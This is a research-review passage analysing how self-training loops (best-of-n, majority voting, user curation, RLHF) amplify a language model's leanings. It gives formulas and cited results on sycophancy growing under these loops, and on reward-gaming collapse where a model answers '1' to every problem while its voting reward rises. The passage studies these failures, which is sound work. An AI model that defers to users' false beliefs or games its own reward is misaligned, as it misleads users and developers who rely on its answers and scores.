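Huang and colleagues first tested best-of-n without training. They drew 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1, kept the one with the highest log-probability and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding. They used up to 256 questions from each of six tasks: competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA) and three sets of university-level multiple-choice questions, in biology, physics and chemistry. The figures below are percentage changes from the accuracy of greedy decoding.

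| Model | MATH | GSM8K | ProntoQA | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | +0.7 | −2.8 | +17.0 | −4.2 | +4.5 | +3.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | +9.9 | +4.1 | +3.2 | +5.9 | +6.0 | −0.9 |
| Phi-3 Small | −0.2 | +4.0 | −6.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −9.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium | −2.1 | −4.4 | +1.8 | −1.5 | +3.3 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +26.1 | +10.5 | −1.1 | +11.8 | +28.6 | +10.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −7.1 | −2.6 | +3.0 | −14.9 | +126.7 | +6.7 |
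| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +3.4 | −11.8 | −10.4 | −0.6 | +6.7 | −7.0 |

Best-of-50 always beat a single response sampled at a temperature of 1, but it did worse than greedy decoding in 18 of the 42 cases. The largest gain over greedy decoding was Llama's in physics, where accuracy more than doubled, from 14.7% to about 33%. Because the starting accuracy was below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, this gain is less informative than Mistral's in mathematics, from roughly 23% to 29%.

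Sampling more responses sometimes made the results worse. Huang and colleagues found two reasons. A weak model's probabilities are a poor guide to correctness, and log-probability favours short responses because every extra token lowers the total. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on GSM8K because the selected responses left out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by response length reduced the number of losses from 18 to 10.

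They then fine-tuned models on the selected responses for four combinations of model and task that had looked promising. A single response from the trained model, sampled at a temperature of 1, beat the original model's greedy accuracy in every case:

| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% |
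| Phi-3.5 Mini, GSM8K | 1.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they come from the best point in each training run. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply at first and took about 90% of the training steps to recover. The figures still support the claim that training can store at least part of what a compute-heavy search finds.

### Extending the theory to many rounds

The rest of the calculation is an extension, since Huang and colleagues always score responses with the original base model. Let L be the log-odds of giving in. If both the score and the KL penalty's reference come from the current model, the difference in reward is L itself, and the optimum adds L/β to the existing log-odds. Each round therefore multiplies L by 1 + 1/β. With a fixed score and a current reference, each round adds only the original log-odds divided by β. With both fixed, the first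 round already reaches the final optimum. With two possible responses, β = 1 and training that reaches its optimum each time, the probability of giving in develops as follows:

| Round | Both fixed | Fixed score, current reference | Both current | Best-of-2 from the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 69% | 96% |
| 3 | 60% | 69% | 83% | 99.8% |
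| 4 | 60% | 73% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 60% | 77% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Under best-of-2, the probability of holding firm is squared in each round, falling from 45% to 20%, 4% and 0.2%. Using the original model's scores in every round would not stop this, because they rank the two responses in the same order and the current model still supplies the samples. The probability of the other response stays at 80% after the first round only if the original model also supplies the samples.

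An anchor to the original model can limit the growth even when the score is recomputed. If the reference stays fixed and the current model supplies the score, the new log-odds are the original log-odds plus L/β, where L is the current log-odds. For β greater than 1, they settle at β/(β − 1) times their original value. With β = 2, the model ends up giving in 60% of the time. With β of 1 or less, the log-odds grow without limit.

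Sharpening also lowers the expected share of the less common behaviour every round, whereas plain copying would leave it unchanged. Once the share is small enough, a sample can miss the behaviour entirely by chance. After three rounds of best-of-2, a sample of 100 responses has an 84% chance of containing no example of holding firm, although that behaviour began at 45%.

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about a loop in which both the score and the reference follow the current model. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of at most 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

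( 1/(γδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ],

for T rounds of n examples each. Here κ₀ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up in any round, and c is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives its own top response on any prompt. Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that the loop overcomes a poor start.

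The bound supports that conclusion less than it appears to. Because c takes the starting model into account, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the permanent term, and extra rounds improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the starting model's most likely response stays the most likely in every round, even as the loop removes the model's uncertainty. This exact calculation points against Fu and colleagues' further suggestion that the loop protects a flawed model from amplifying its own biases.

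### Low temperature as a slow form of sharpening

Many loops sharpen without an explicit score because they sample at a temperature below 1. If a single token decides between the two behaviours, sampling at temperature T multiplies their log-odds by 1/T. A model that learns the resulting frequencies has these new log-odds at a temperature of 1, and the next round multiplies them by 1/T again. At a temperature of 0.8, giving in rises from 55% to 99% in about 14 rounds. At 0.9, the same rise takes about 30 rounds.

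Across a whole response, low temperature and sharpening can pull in different directions, because temperature rescales each token's probabilities without regard to what may follow. Tomihari and Sato derive the exact difference. Take two candidate tokens, a and b, and compare their odds under the power distribution with their odds under a temperature of 1/α. The first odds divided by the second equal

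exp( (1 − α) · (H_a − H_b) ),

where H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies of order α of the continuations after each token, a measure of how spread out those continuations are. Since α is greater than 1, the power distribution penalises a token that many different continuations can follow.

Suppose the first token of a response is either a, with probability 55%, or b, with probability 45%. Two equally likely continuations can follow a, but only one can follow b. Sampling each token at a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of a to 60%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete responses and renormalising lowers it from 55% to 43%, because the most likely complete response starts with b.

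In practice, lowering the temperature can achieve much of the gain from power sampling. Tomihari and Sato tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Ordinary sampling was correct 50.8% of the time, a temperature of 0.25 raised this to 68.3%, and power sampling with α = 4 reached 71.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on power-sampled answers to 500 other problems. The trained model scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling and 72.2% at a temperature of 0.25. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a similar result for a different training method. Single answers from its trained model achieved 94% of the gain that a sampler got from 16 candidates per question.

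### Does likely mean good?

Sharpening is useful in practice only if a model's likely responses also tend to be good. Karan and Du (2025) provided strong evidence for this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, where power sampling from a base model, without further training, could match a leading reinforcement learning method on reasoning. Huang and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses, and the correct ones were generally more likely. However, they pooled all the questions, so the pattern may arise because easy questions produce answers that are both more likely and more often correct. That would not show that sharpening helps, because sharpening can only move probability between responses to the same question.

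The effect on a single question has an exact formula, which Tomihari and Sato derive in a general form and Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, develop for answers that are either right or wrong. If P is the probability of a correct response at exponent α, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) · (μ_C − μ_I),

where μ_C and μ_I are the average log-probabilities, under the base model, of the correct and incorrect responses that the sharpened model produces. More sharpening helps if correct responses are more likely on average, and hurts if they are less likely. Tomihari and Sato checked the relationship with artificial rewards and found that the gain grew roughly in proportion to the covariance between reward and log-probability. They also sharpened a model with random weights, which raised its log-probabilities but left its accuracy at zero.

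Sharpening can improve accuracy at one value of α and reduce it at a larger one, because accuracy under extreme sharpening depends only on whether the single most likely response is correct. Suppose two correct responses have a probability of 0.30 each, one incorrect response has 0.32, and eight other incorrect responses have 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities (α = 2) mostly removes the unlikely errors, so accuracy rises from 60% to 64%. Accuracy then falls to 61% at α = 4 and 42% at α = 16, and approaches zero as α increases further.

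When β = 1 and both the score and the reference are renewed each round of the many-round loop, the exponent doubles each round, so those figures describe accuracy after one, two and four rounds. After six rounds, accuracy would be 3%. A developer who stopped after one round would report an improvement. He, Zuo and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in experiments with confidence and voting rewards, although their rewards were not identical to this one.

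Real questions differ in how much sharpening works best. Xiao and colleagues tested exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 questions from MATH500. Accuracy peaked at 16 for one question, had already reached 100% at 2 for another, and peaked in between for others. The best single exponent for all 20 was 2, but its average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than when each question used its own best exponent. Some of that gap is probably noise, since choosing the highest of five estimates from limited samples favours those that are high by chance.

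*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) questions whether earlier successes came from the power distribution. It found that the usual samplers do not converge to that distribution with realistic amounts of computing and instead act as a search for high-probability responses. In one case, 64 candidate answers had only six distinct beginnings. A simple rule that repeatedly kept the most likely partial responses reproduced most of the gains.

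They then trained models of about four and seven billion parameters to match the power distribution much more closely. The gains were noisy and exceeded those from low temperature only when the base model was already reasonably good at the task.

A modest amount of this training also raised pass@k, even though the method concentrates probability, possibly because errors are more scattered than correct answers. If a correct response has a probability of 5% and 95 different errors have 1% each, squaring the probabilities and renormalising raises the correct response to 21%. Sharpening can therefore make a rare response more likely if each of the alternatives is even rarer.

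The formula for dP/dα applies to any property that a response either has or lacks, including giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Sharpening makes giving in more common only if the responses that give in have a higher average log-probability than those that don't. The figure of 0.55 isn't enough to tell whether they do, because it is a total over thousands of differently worded responses.

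## Majority voting, and whether wordings, answers or behaviours are counted

Majority voting depends on this kind of total, because it rewards every response in the largest group, however unlikely its wording. If responses are grouped by whether they give in or hold firm, the total of 0.55 is enough to predict which group will be larger in a large sample.

### What one vote does to the odds

He and colleagues work out the size of the effect from the closed-form solution given earlier, with the current model as the reference. Since only majority responses earn the reward of 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of each by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the majority group starts with a total probability of p, it ends with

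p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p ).

One round therefore multiplies the majority's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), which adds 1/β to its log-odds. With β = 1, the probability of giving in rises from 55% to 77%, then 90%, then 96% over three rounds, and passes 99% in the fifth. These figures are upper limits, because He and colleagues take only one gradient step after each vote, which covers only part of the distance to the optimum.

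The ceiling does not depend on the size of the lead. If two behaviours have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, one round of majority voting with β = 1 can raise the leading one to 73%, whereas likelihood sharpening with the same β would raise it to 50.2%.

Some methods use a softer score. EMPO, as described by He and colleagues, groups responses by meaning and rewards each in proportion to its group's share of the sample. The difference in reward between the two behaviours is then 2p − 1, which is only 0.1 at the start. With β = 1, giving in would rise to 57% after one round, 73% after four and 95% after seven.

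If the reference stays at the original model and the same behaviour keeps winning, its growth stops at 77% when β = 1. A smaller β raises this ceiling. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues set β to 0.001 in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At that value the odds could grow by a factor of e^1000, so the penalty imposed no practical ceiling.

### What the convergence theorem needs

He and colleagues prove a theorem about repeated votes. In the main text, they assume that the same answer wins every vote and that its probability rises every round. They conclude that this answer's probability converges to 1 and that the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round.

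A rise in every round is not enough for that conclusion. A probability that went from 0.55 to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.725, with each gain half the size of the last, would rise forever without passing 0.75.

The proof in their appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to that round's optimum. Writing α for e^(1/β), each update then multiplies the combined probability of all the other answers by at most

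1 − η · (α − 1)p / ( 1 + (α − 1)p ).

This factor is below 1 in the first round and falls as p rises, so the other answers' probability shrinks to zero at least geometrically. The bound from He and colleagues is slightly wrong because it applies the value the factor approaches as p nears 1 to every earlier round. Their conclusion still holds, but the probability shrinks more slowly in the early rounds than they state. With β = 1 and updates that reach the optimum, the probability of holding firm falls to 51% of its previous value in the first round, compared with 37% under the stated rate.

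The proof therefore shows that an answer's probability approaches 1 if the answer never loses a vote and the updates never become negligible relative to the probability it has yet to gain. The second condition is hard to meet when the probability is already close to 1. Common training algorithms compare each response's reward with the average for its prompt, so a vote in which all the responses agree produces no update. With eight responses and p = 0.99, that happens 92% of the time. The probability is therefore likely to approach 1 more slowly than geometrically, although this matters little to a user who already sees the behaviour 99 times in 100.

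### Small votes can elect the minority

He and colleagues use the law of large numbers to justify the other assumption, that the majority vote keeps the same winner. As the sample grows, its most common answer becomes the model's most probable answer, and training then only increases that answer's lead over the others.

The argument is weak when the model only slightly favours one behaviour and the sample is small. If a model gives in with probability 0.55, a majority vote among nine responses selects holding firm about 38% of the time. With 64 responses, the number Zuo and colleagues used, it still does so about 21% of the time. With 1,024, the figure is below 0.1%.

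One such result can reverse the model's lean. With β = 1 and an update that reaches the optimum, a single win for holding firm cuts the probability of giving in from 55% to 31%, so holding firm becomes more likely to win the next vote. If every vote used nine responses, about 36% of runs would end with the model always holding firm. Smaller updates make the outcome more predictable, because many votes take place before the lead changes much. With β = 10, only about one run in six would end with the model always holding firm.

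He and colleagues tested stability on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time and counting 1,024 responses in every vote. The winning answer never changed. The leading answers' probabilities rose from between 6.6% and 15.1% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. An answer therefore doesn't need a majority to win. One that the model gives one time in fifteen can become almost certain if every other answer is rarer.

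This test provides little evidence about the ordinary training runs, which used eight responses per vote. An answer with a probability of 6.6% is missing from 58% of eight-response samples, so it cannot win those votes.

### Long runs on mathematics problems

Most voting experiments measure accuracy in mathematics. Their long runs are still informative about behaviour, because they show what a voting loop does after hundreds of rounds.

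He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition-style problems. At first it matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Later its voting reward kept rising while its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem, and nearly every setting led to the same decline. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

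How a run failed depended on what its reward measured. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short. Two rewards that averaged the model's certainty over tokens led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Voting on final answers gives no advantage to short or repetitive text. Runs that used it declined more slowly, as did runs that used the self-certainty reward Zhao and colleagues introduced.

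He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. This experiment rewarded the average log-probability per token, so it is evidence about likelihood sharpening rather than voting. Training changed whether the model's greedy answer was correct for only three problems: two answers became correct and one became incorrect. For the other 22, the answer stayed correct or stayed incorrect, and the model became more confident in it.

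A model can win every majority vote unanimously by giving the same answer to every problem, whether or not that answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics question. Shafayat and colleagues saw a real training run end in almost the same way, with the answer 1.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 responses per problem. On two easier datasets, training on majority votes gave roughly the same results as training on correct answers. On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, just as the voting reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1.

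The convergence theorem does not predict this ending. If the answer that first won the vote on each problem had kept winning, the model would have become certain of thousands of different answers, and 1 cannot have been the original favourite on most problems. The share of problems with a correct winner would also have stayed constant. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tracked that share while training three Qwen3 models and found that it fell steadily before performance collapsed, so the winners must have changed during training. The theorem treats each prompt separately, whereas a model with shared weights can learn a single answer that wins on every problem.

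Runs on small datasets fit the theorem better. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Performance stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, while larger sets led to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of one competition. For nearly every problem, the model soon settled on a single answer, and its accuracy remained high. They suggest that training stops changing the model once it answers each problem the same way every time, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which its answers still vary.

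In one small run, He and colleagues used 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the winning answer was still wrong on every problem, and almost all of the model's responses to each problem agreed. Yet its accuracy improved on two other sets of problems. A model can therefore become nearly certain of particular mistakes while the benchmark scores that developers watch go up.

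The starting model also affects how long voting helps. He and colleagues ran seven models with settings that speed up collapse, and they lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that voting improved only models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved briefly on science questions but after 500 steps collapsed towards a single output.

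Shafayat and colleagues delayed or prevented the collapse by stopping training early, restricting it to the easiest third of the problems, or taking all the winning answers from the original model before training began. When the winners are fixed in advance, a model can't change what counts as correct by answering 1 to everything. Fixing them would not protect the model at 0.55, because giving in would already win a large vote held before training.

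### Wrong votes that cancel out

Wang and colleagues tested whether wrong answers winning the vote caused the collapse. When they excluded every problem where this happened from the updates, training became stable. They concluded that wrong winning answers reinforce the model's mistakes until it collapses.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, take a different view of what a wrong vote does. Each update adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems and applies the total to shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, most of the change in the model's output on a given problem came from the other problems' adjustments, and less than 1% came from its own.

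In the first batch for the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. To a first approximation, the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because the correct majority answers on other problems outweighed the wrong one. Wrong majority answers therefore matter mainly if they push the model in a common direction.

Wilson and colleagues express this with a formula. Suppose a share ε of the B problems in a batch have wrong winners. Let s_e be the typical size of the error that such a problem contributes at right angles to the correct update, and s_g the typical size of one problem's correct adjustment. Let ρ_e measure how far the errors from different problems point the same way, and ρ_g do the same for the correct adjustments. If R is the size of the total misdirected part relative to the correct update, then

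R² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · ( 1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e ) / ( 1 + (B − 1)ρ_g ).

When the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is zero and R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, no matter how many winners are wrong. When the errors share a direction, R never falls below about ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

In their measurements, the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. After they corrected for sampling noise, the expected update from voting pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers for all five models, within the margin of error.

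They then flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, which left the direction of the update intact. When they instead flipped 20% by a single rule, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell from 1 to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, the cosine was slightly negative, so training would have moved the model away from correct answers.

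Training also corrected some wrong majority answers on problems the model had not seen. The original model's most common answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, the most common answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone.

These results apply only to early training, since Wilson and colleagues followed the model for just 20 steps. By then, training on true answers had raised the accuracy of a 64-response vote on MATH500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

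This is compatible with what Wang and colleagues saw, because unrelated mistakes can cancel out early on and a shared shortcut can take over later. Once a model starts giving one answer to everything, nearly all its majority answers are wrong, so a filter that removes wrong majority answers also removes the reward for the shortcut. The filtering experiment therefore cannot show whether ordinary mistakes or the shortcut caused the collapse.

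The cancellation probably does little to stop a behavioural lean from growing. Two wrong answers to different mathematics problems may have nothing in common, but giving in to a user about history and giving in to one about medicine could both strengthen the same habit of deference. If the model gives in 55% of the time on thousands of prompts, votes for giving in are likely to push it in a common direction, and a large batch would add these pushes together instead of averaging them out. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where many prompts share an error, such as a widely held misconception.

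### The unit counted decides the winner

So far the vote has been between two groups of responses, those that give in and those that hold firm. Counting the same responses differently can reverse the result.

Suppose a model gives in 60% of the time, using 600 equally likely wordings, and holds firm 40% of the time, using 10 equally likely wordings. Each wording that gives in then has a probability of 0.1%, and each wording that holds firm has a probability of 4%. The ten most likely wordings all hold firm, although the more likely behaviour is giving in. This could easily happen if the model had a few stock phrases for disagreeing and many ways to agree.

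The table shows how each kind of counting affects this model when β = 1, each update reaches the optimum, each vote uses many samples, and each round uses the latest model for both the score and the reference.

| What the loop scores | Leader at the start | Giving in after one round | Giving in after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the exact wording | Ten wordings that hold firm, at 4% each | 4% | 0% |
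| Votes for exact wordings | One of those ten, by chance | 56% | 0% |
| Votes for behaviours | Giving in, at 60% | 80% | 100% |

With log-probability as the score, the first round squares each wording's probability. The 600 wordings that give in then have a combined weight of 600 × 0.001², or 0.0006, while the ten that hold firm have a combined weight of 10 × 0.04², or 0.016. Sharpening by likelihood therefore cuts the share of answers that give in from 60% to about 4% in one round, whereas voting on behaviours increases it.

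The two methods also treat variety differently. A vote on behaviours gives the same reward to all 600 wordings that give in, so the optimal update keeps their relative frequencies. The model would become certain to give in but would still do so in hundreds of different wordings, and a developer who monitored the variety of the text might notice little change. In the limit of their theorem, He and colleagues also describe these proportions as preserved, although their proof tracks only the winner's total probability. An ordinary gradient step need not keep the proportions within a group.

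Mathematics benchmarks usually count final answers, which are broader than wordings but narrower than behaviours. Different derivations that reach the same number are counted together, while different wrong answers are counted separately. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of 60 wrong answers, each with a probability of 1%. The correct answer wins the vote easily, even though the model is usually wrong. If the vote grouped all the wrong answers together, they would win. Voting therefore works in mathematics partly because mistakes are spread across many answers, which cannot happen when a behaviour has only two options.

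Counting final answers can favour sycophancy. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and the model repeats it 40% of the time, gives the correct answer 35% of the time and gives some other wrong answer 25% of the time. The user's suggestion is the most common answer, even though 60% of responses reject it, because those responses are split between different answers. A vote on final answers therefore picks the suggestion, and one round of training with β = 1 raises its share from 40% to 64%. If the vote counts behaviours instead, rejecting the suggestion wins, and the same round of training reduces the share of responses that repeat it to 20%.

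Open-ended conversation may have no final answer to count. He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack suitable rules for extracting and comparing answers. A developer using voting there must choose a classifier or a measure of similarity in meaning, and that choice can determine which behaviour becomes more common. If apologetic and enthusiastic agreement are counted separately, a single form of disagreement might get the most votes, while counting them together could reverse the result.

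### The same average can hide different rates

A model's average rate of giving in across a set of prompts, say 20%, does not determine the effect of majority voting, because the vote is taken separately for each prompt.

If the model gives in 20% of the time on every prompt, giving in is always the minority behaviour. With β = 1, majority votes over many samples reduce it to 8%, then 3%, then 1% over three rounds. Likelihood sharpening would also remove it if the responses within each behaviour were equally spread out.

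The same average could come from a model that always gives in on a fifth of the prompts and never does so on the rest. Every vote is then unanimous and voting has nothing to change. If each prompt evolves separately and the larger behaviour always wins, the average ends up equal to the share of prompts on which giving in started in the lead:

| Rate of giving in on individual prompts | Average at the start | Average after many rounds |
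|---|---|---|
| 20% on every prompt | 20% | 0% |
| 100% on a fifth of prompts, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |
| 60% on a third of prompts, 0% on the rest | 20% | 33% |
| 55% on every prompt | 55% | 100% |
| 90% on half of prompts, 20% on the other half | 55% | 50% |

The same rule can therefore raise an average of 55% to 100% or lower it slightly. In the last case the average barely changes, although the model goes from mixed behaviour to fully predictable behaviour on each prompt.

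Shared weights complicate these predictions because updates from some prompts can change the model's behaviour on others, including prompts where the responses already agree and so contribute nothing to the update. If the model always gives in on some prompts and holds firm 80% of the time on the others, only the second group produces a training signal. That signal favours holding firm and might weaken deference on the first group too. The effect could equally be harmful, with deference spreading from prompts where the model gives in slightly more often than not to prompts where it used to hold firm.

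To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several responses to each prompt. One response to each of 20,000 prompts would give a precise average but no information about how the rate varies between prompts. Twenty responses to each of 1,000 prompts would show whether the model behaves inconsistently on most prompts, or consistently on each prompt but differently from one prompt to another.

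## Selection by a judge or by users, and the case of sycophancy

Likelihood sharpening and majority voting score outputs using the model's own probabilities, so the loop strengthens a behaviour only if it is already the most probable by some measure. But a judge or a user can prefer a behaviour that the model rarely shows. If that preference stays the same in every round, the behaviour becomes more common even if it starts out very rare.

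### Picking one response out of K

Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains pictures that users of the generator Midjourney picked this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which each new model trains only on pictures that users picked.

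In their model of the user, every response y has a fixed reward r(y). The user sees K responses and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(y). Between two responses whose rewards differ by 0.5, the user picks the better one 62% of the time. If p_t is the current model, the share of y among the picks is

p_t(y) · E[ K · e^r(y) / ( e^r(y) + Σ e^r(y_i) ) ],

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 responses and E averages over the ways they could turn out. When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r under the current model. The fraction then approaches e^r(y) divided by that average. A model that copies the picks exactly has therefore multiplied each response's probability by e^r(y) and rescaled.

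After t rounds, the probability of y is proportional to p_0(y) · e^(t·r(y)). This is the closed-form solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the original model is the reference and the penalty coefficient β is 1/t. Ten rounds of users picking favourites therefore have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, even though nobody has specified a reward or a penalty.

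Suppose a model shows some behaviour 5% of the time, and users reward it 0.5 more than the alternative. Its odds start at 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, and each round multiplies them by e^0.5, about 1.65. After six rounds the odds have grown by a factor of e³, about 20.1, which puts them just above even, so the model shows the behaviour 51% of the time. The share passes 99% in the sixteenth round.

A smaller K slows this down, because the fraction in the formula can never exceed K and because a small group often contains no example of the rarer behaviour. The exact figures for the same behaviour are:

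| Round | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| 6 | 17% | 31% | 51% |
| 9 | 29% | 57% | 83% |
| 12 | 45% | 81% | 96% |

These users often pick the worse response. A judge that always picked the better one would spread the behaviour much faster, however small its advantage. With four responses per prompt, the chosen response would lack the behaviour only if all four did, so the behaviour's share would rise from 5% to 19%, 56% and then 96% over three rounds.

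A low starting share causes surprisingly little delay. With an advantage of 0.5 and a large K, a behaviour that starts at one in a thousand responses takes the lead after 14 rounds, and one that starts at one in a million takes the lead after 28. This calculation assumes that the behaviour appears in the samples, but a round of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing no example of the one-in-a-million behaviour.

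The initial lean of the model that gives in with probability 0.55 hardly matters. If users prefer the model to give in by a margin of 0.5, it does so more than 99% of the time after nine rounds. If they prefer it to hold firm by the same margin, it gives in less than 1% of the time after ten rounds.

### What remains in the long run

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the responses with the highest reward. Each round raises the average of e^r, where r is the reward, by an amount at least proportional to the variance of e^r, so the average stops rising only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. The proof assumes that the reward never changes, that each model fits its data perfectly and that the original model gives the highest-reward responses some probability.

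Behaviours with equal rewards keep their original ratio, because each round multiplies both by the same number. If a model corrects users politely 4% of the time and bluntly 1% of the time, and users like both equally and prefer them to everything else, the loop ends with 80% polite corrections and 20% blunt ones. With finite samples, drift would slowly change this ratio. A slight preference would also change it. If the reward for blunt corrections were 0.02 higher, they would overtake polite ones after 70 rounds.

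Adding data from the original distribution in every round can stop the preferred behaviour from taking over. In the example with a 5% behaviour and a very large K, the preferred behaviour levels off at about 11% if half of each round's data comes from the original distribution, and at about 53% if only a fifth does. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that such a mixture keeps the average of e^r above its starting value and keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution.

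### When a learned reward favours agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is usually a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimising a model against such a reward makes it more likely to agree with a user's false belief, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

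Let p be the original probability of agreeing. Let m_A be the average of e^(r/β) over the responses that agree, m_C the average over those that correct the user, and Z the average over all responses. At the optimum, the probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p) · (m_A − m_C) / Z.

Sycophancy therefore rises on a prompt exactly when m_A exceeds m_C. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the model almost always or almost never agrees with the false belief, and a model that never agrees cannot learn to do so in this way.

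If β is large, so that training changes little, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses receive a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation (smaller β), a few very high rewards can make sycophancy rise even if agreeing responses have the lower mean. Suppose every correction receives 0.2, while 10% of agreeing responses receive 1 and the rest receive 0, for a mean of 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues showed that successive rounds of picking with a very large K are equivalent to β = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A model that starts by agreeing 55% of the time would agree 54% of the time after one round, 57% after two, 78% after four and 99% after eight. Because the rate falls before it rises, a developer who checked only the first round would conclude that the loop reduced sycophancy.

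Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to people's choices. If the reward model can represent those choices exactly, the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses has the same sign as the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. The average log-odds can favour one response while the overall win rate favours the other. Suppose people choose the agreeing response with 60% probability in nine-tenths of comparisons and with 1% probability in the rest. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so correcting responses get the higher mean reward.

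To see how often rewards favour agreement in practice, they took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-n selection to a model's own responses. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

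The suggested remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to keep the probability of agreement at its original level, which is 55% in the example. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should become markedly more sycophantic at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers had published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage. They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often it agrees with an opinion the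 user has stated. ELEPHANT measures flattery and undue validation in personal advice. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
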